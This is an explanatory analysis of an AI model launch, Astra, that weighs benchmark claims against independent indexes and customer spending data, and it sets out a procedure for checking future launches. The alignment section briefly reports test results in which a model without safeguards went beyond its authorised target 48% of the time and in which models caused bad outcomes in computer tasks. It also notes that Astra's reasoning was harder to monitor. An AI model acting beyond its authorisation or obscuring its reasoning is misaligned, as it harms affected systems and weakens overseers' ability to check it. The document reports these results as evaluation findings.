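Outside results on the first two benchmarks support OpenAI's scores. Its AutomationBench scores are within a point of the outside ones, even though Artificial Analysis used a private set of tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was smaller on OpenAI's page than in Artificial Analysis's later results. The DeepSWE programming scores are less reassuring, because Astra beats its predecessor on OpenAI's page but loses to it in the outside test. The two testers may have used different settings.

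### Why the indexes named different leaders

An index can change the leader simply by giving more weight to one subject. Suppose that Alder 3, the invented model, leads Birch 2 by 10 points in mathematics and trails it by 6 in coding. If an index gives mathematics a weight of *w* and coding the rest, Alder 3's overall lead is

10*w* − 6(1 − *w*) = 16*w* − 6

Alder 3 comes first if mathematics counts for more than 37.5% and second if it counts for less. Both rankings would be honest summaries of the same scores.

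Astra and Fable 5.1 have a similar split between subjects. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern in Anthropic's models in May, so it predates the September launches. The index Artificial Analysis used on launch day combined nine tests, listed in its *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, and none was devoted to mathematics, Astra's best subject.

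The two organisations also combine scores differently. Artificial Analysis gives each test a fixed weight, while Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of many models and gives harder ones more weight. Epoch AI's index can include scores that developers chose to report, but it adds scores from its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of cherry-picking.

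Astra's two-point lead on Epoch AI's index is also within the margin of error. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro, a model from April, at about 162, with an interval from 159 to 165. With similar intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1, the index can't show which is better.

### How Astra caught up in six days

The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its index. It added AA-Briefcase and a test of reading long professional documents, and removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models all scored above 90%. To make the index harder to game, it also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now four points ahead of Sol.

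Within days, Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, which replaced an older version of Terminal-Bench with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the banking test with AutomationBench. Astra and Fable 5.1 now tied at 53, and Sol scored 47. By 9 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 were also tied at 62 on its coding-agent index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Neither company had to change its model for this to happen. Fable 5.1's score fell by 13 points between the launch-day index and version 4.3, and Sol's by 14, because the new tests were harder. Astra's fell by only eight. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% of the new index, so Astra's 19-point lead over Sol on that test contributes about 1.9 points of its six-point lead on the index.

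The new tests suited Astra. Two of them were among the five that OpenAI had put first, and Astra had regressed on the banking test that Artificial Analysis dropped. This isn't good evidence of favouritism, because Artificial Analysis said it had planned the changes for months and held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. Private tests should also make it harder for any lab to train for the index. But the episode shows that an outside tester's choice of benchmarks can matter as much as a developer's.

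An index score therefore needs a version and a date. Artificial Analysis has since listed Astra at 57, but that doesn't mean the model improved by four points after September.

### Which claims hold up

| OpenAI's claim | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is better than Sol | Four points ahead on Epoch AI's index; level on Artificial Analysis's at launch, then six ahead | Supported, with exceptions |
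| It leads in mathematics | Record score on Epoch AI's mathematics index | Supported |
| It leads in automating office workflows | Artificial Analysis found almost the same scores | Supported |
| It scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% in the standard harness | Supported in one setting |
| It leads in computer use | OpenAI's three tests, all without Fable 5.1 | Supported against some rivals |
| It is the most intelligent model | Narrowly first on one index; behind Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3, then tied for first, on the other | Depends on the index |
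| It is the best at software engineering | Behind Fable 5.1 on both outside coding indexes at first; later tied on one | Not supported |
| It is the most aligned model | One comparison with rivals, on OpenAI's own test | Not supported |

"Not supported" means that the evidence falls short of the claim, which may still be true. On software engineering, OpenAI's own table shows at least one Claude model ahead of Astra in three of the six coding rows. Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 supports a narrower claim about command-line work.

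The computer-use claim also depends on settings. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 beats the score OpenAI reported for Claude Opus 5, but not the one Google had published a day earlier under different settings.

OpenAI has good evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a test based on the July attack on Hugging Face, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But only one of the six alignment rows includes other companies' models. In that row, Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of computer tasks and Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. OpenAI used a generic harness to make the comparison fair, but noted that the companies' safeguards and tools still differed.

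One internal test against three Claude models is thin support for a claim about the whole world. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on outside alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which are a better starting point than the slogan for judging the model's alignment.

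Astra's cybersecurity scores are impressive, but they come from a version of the model that most customers can't use. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without its production safeguards. The version OpenAI released refuses to write working exploits.

### What customers' spending adds

Customers adopted Astra quickly. About two weeks after its release, Reuters reported that Astra had about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, compared with 8% for Claude Fable, and that OpenAI had just overtaken Anthropic on OpenRouter.

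This is useful evidence in Astra's favour. A company can tune a model for a benchmark much more easily than it can get thousands of businesses to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. But two weeks is too short to know whether they kept paying, and some of the spending was probably on trials.

Spending also depends on price. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol at maximum effort. An OpenAI customer who moved the same work from Sol to Astra would therefore have raised OpenAI's share of spending, even if nobody had left Anthropic.

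Comparing spending on Astra and Fable probably understates how much Astra was used. Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. If business tasks had the same relative costs, spending shares of 13% for Astra and 8% for Fable would mean Astra did nearly four times as many tasks (13 ÷ 3.26 compared with 8 ÷ 7.63). This is only a rough illustration, because real workloads differ and Ramp's figure for Claude Fable may include older versions.

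A model can win customers by being cheaper, faster or easier to get. OpenAI included Astra in existing ChatGPT subscriptions and sold it through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The adoption figures support the claim that Astra was useful and good value, but they are weak evidence that it was more capable than Fable 5.1, because a model of equal ability at less than half the cost would also have sold well.

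### A procedure for the next launch

1. **List the newest rivals and look for the gaps.** Fable 5.1 has no score in 23 of OpenAI's 40 rows. Missing columns are easier to overlook than blank cells. OpenAI compared Astra with models from Anthropic and Google only, so Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which was ahead of Astra on Artificial Analysis's launch-day index, doesn't appear. Neither does xAI's Grok 4.6, which came within two points of Astra on that company's version of AutomationBench.

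2. **Compare the tests with those the lab used before.** For each test that has gone, look for a reason that would apply whatever the new model scored. OpenAI had publicly explained its objections to SWE-bench Pro in July. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced an older version that OpenAI had used for GPT-5.5, and Artificial Analysis made the same change. OpenAI gave no comparable explanation for leaving out GDPval.

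3. **Read the footnotes and save a copy of the page.** Check whether both models had the same harness, effort level, number of attempts and safeguards. Scores may also change. Forlini found that Astra's rate on OpenAI's internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. For a time, Astra therefore seemed to hallucinate almost five times less than Sol instead of three times less. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't even give the number of questions in the test.

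4. **Look for outside results on launch day and again a week later.** Use scores on the same benchmarks to check the company's numbers, and a broad index to check its choice of benchmarks. Use more than one index if the lead is only a few points.

5. **Judge the predecessor and the rival separately.** On the evidence available by 9 September, Astra was better than Sol overall but worse at some tasks. It was roughly level with Fable 5.1 overall, stronger in mathematics, and probably weaker or equal in software engineering.

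The steps take perhaps half an hour for a major launch. A reader with only five minutes could just look up the newest rival on an independent index. On 3 September, that alone would have cast doubt on the claim "most intelligent".

### What different readers should conclude

A **buyer** can choose a model for their own tasks without knowing which is best overall. Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list price, but Astra used about a third as many output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis's index, so it cost less than half as much for the same score. A company with many routine tasks had good reason to try it. A software company already using Claude Code had less reason to switch, although Artificial Analysis found Astra about 40% cheaper per coding task.

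Results in the buyer's own field are more useful than a general ranking. Artificial Analysis now has separate indexes for law, healthcare, engineering and economics. The best test is still a sample of the buyer's own work, graded by someone who knows what a good result looks like. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's own index, on real tasks from that organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

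A **journalist** has to write before most of the evidence is in, so attribution matters most. "OpenAI says Astra beats Fable 5.1 on most tests where it gave both scores" would have been accurate on launch day, and a reporter could have added the figures Artificial Analysis had already published. "OpenAI releases the world's best model" went beyond the evidence. Reporters should also return to the story when scores change, and they can ask the company what it changed. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes are normal because labs are still settling the model version and test settings, but that companies should say what they changed.

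For someone tracking AI progress, which company is ahead matters less than whether the best score is rising faster than before. Epoch AI's index gave GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 about 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, the best model in early September would have scored about 166, which is what Astra scored. Greg Brockman's "generational leap" was therefore in line with the existing trend on this measure. The mathematics record is more notable, and so are the new results on gaps between prime numbers that OpenAI published with the model, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the choice of comparator or harness.

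Launch pages are still worth reading. They are reliable on prices, availability and what a company wants to sell, and fairly reliable on whether a model improved on its predecessor when both were tested with the same settings. They are most convincing when the company reports something unflattering. OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent a 4.5-point deficit to Fable 5.1 or to announce that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, so readers can largely believe both.
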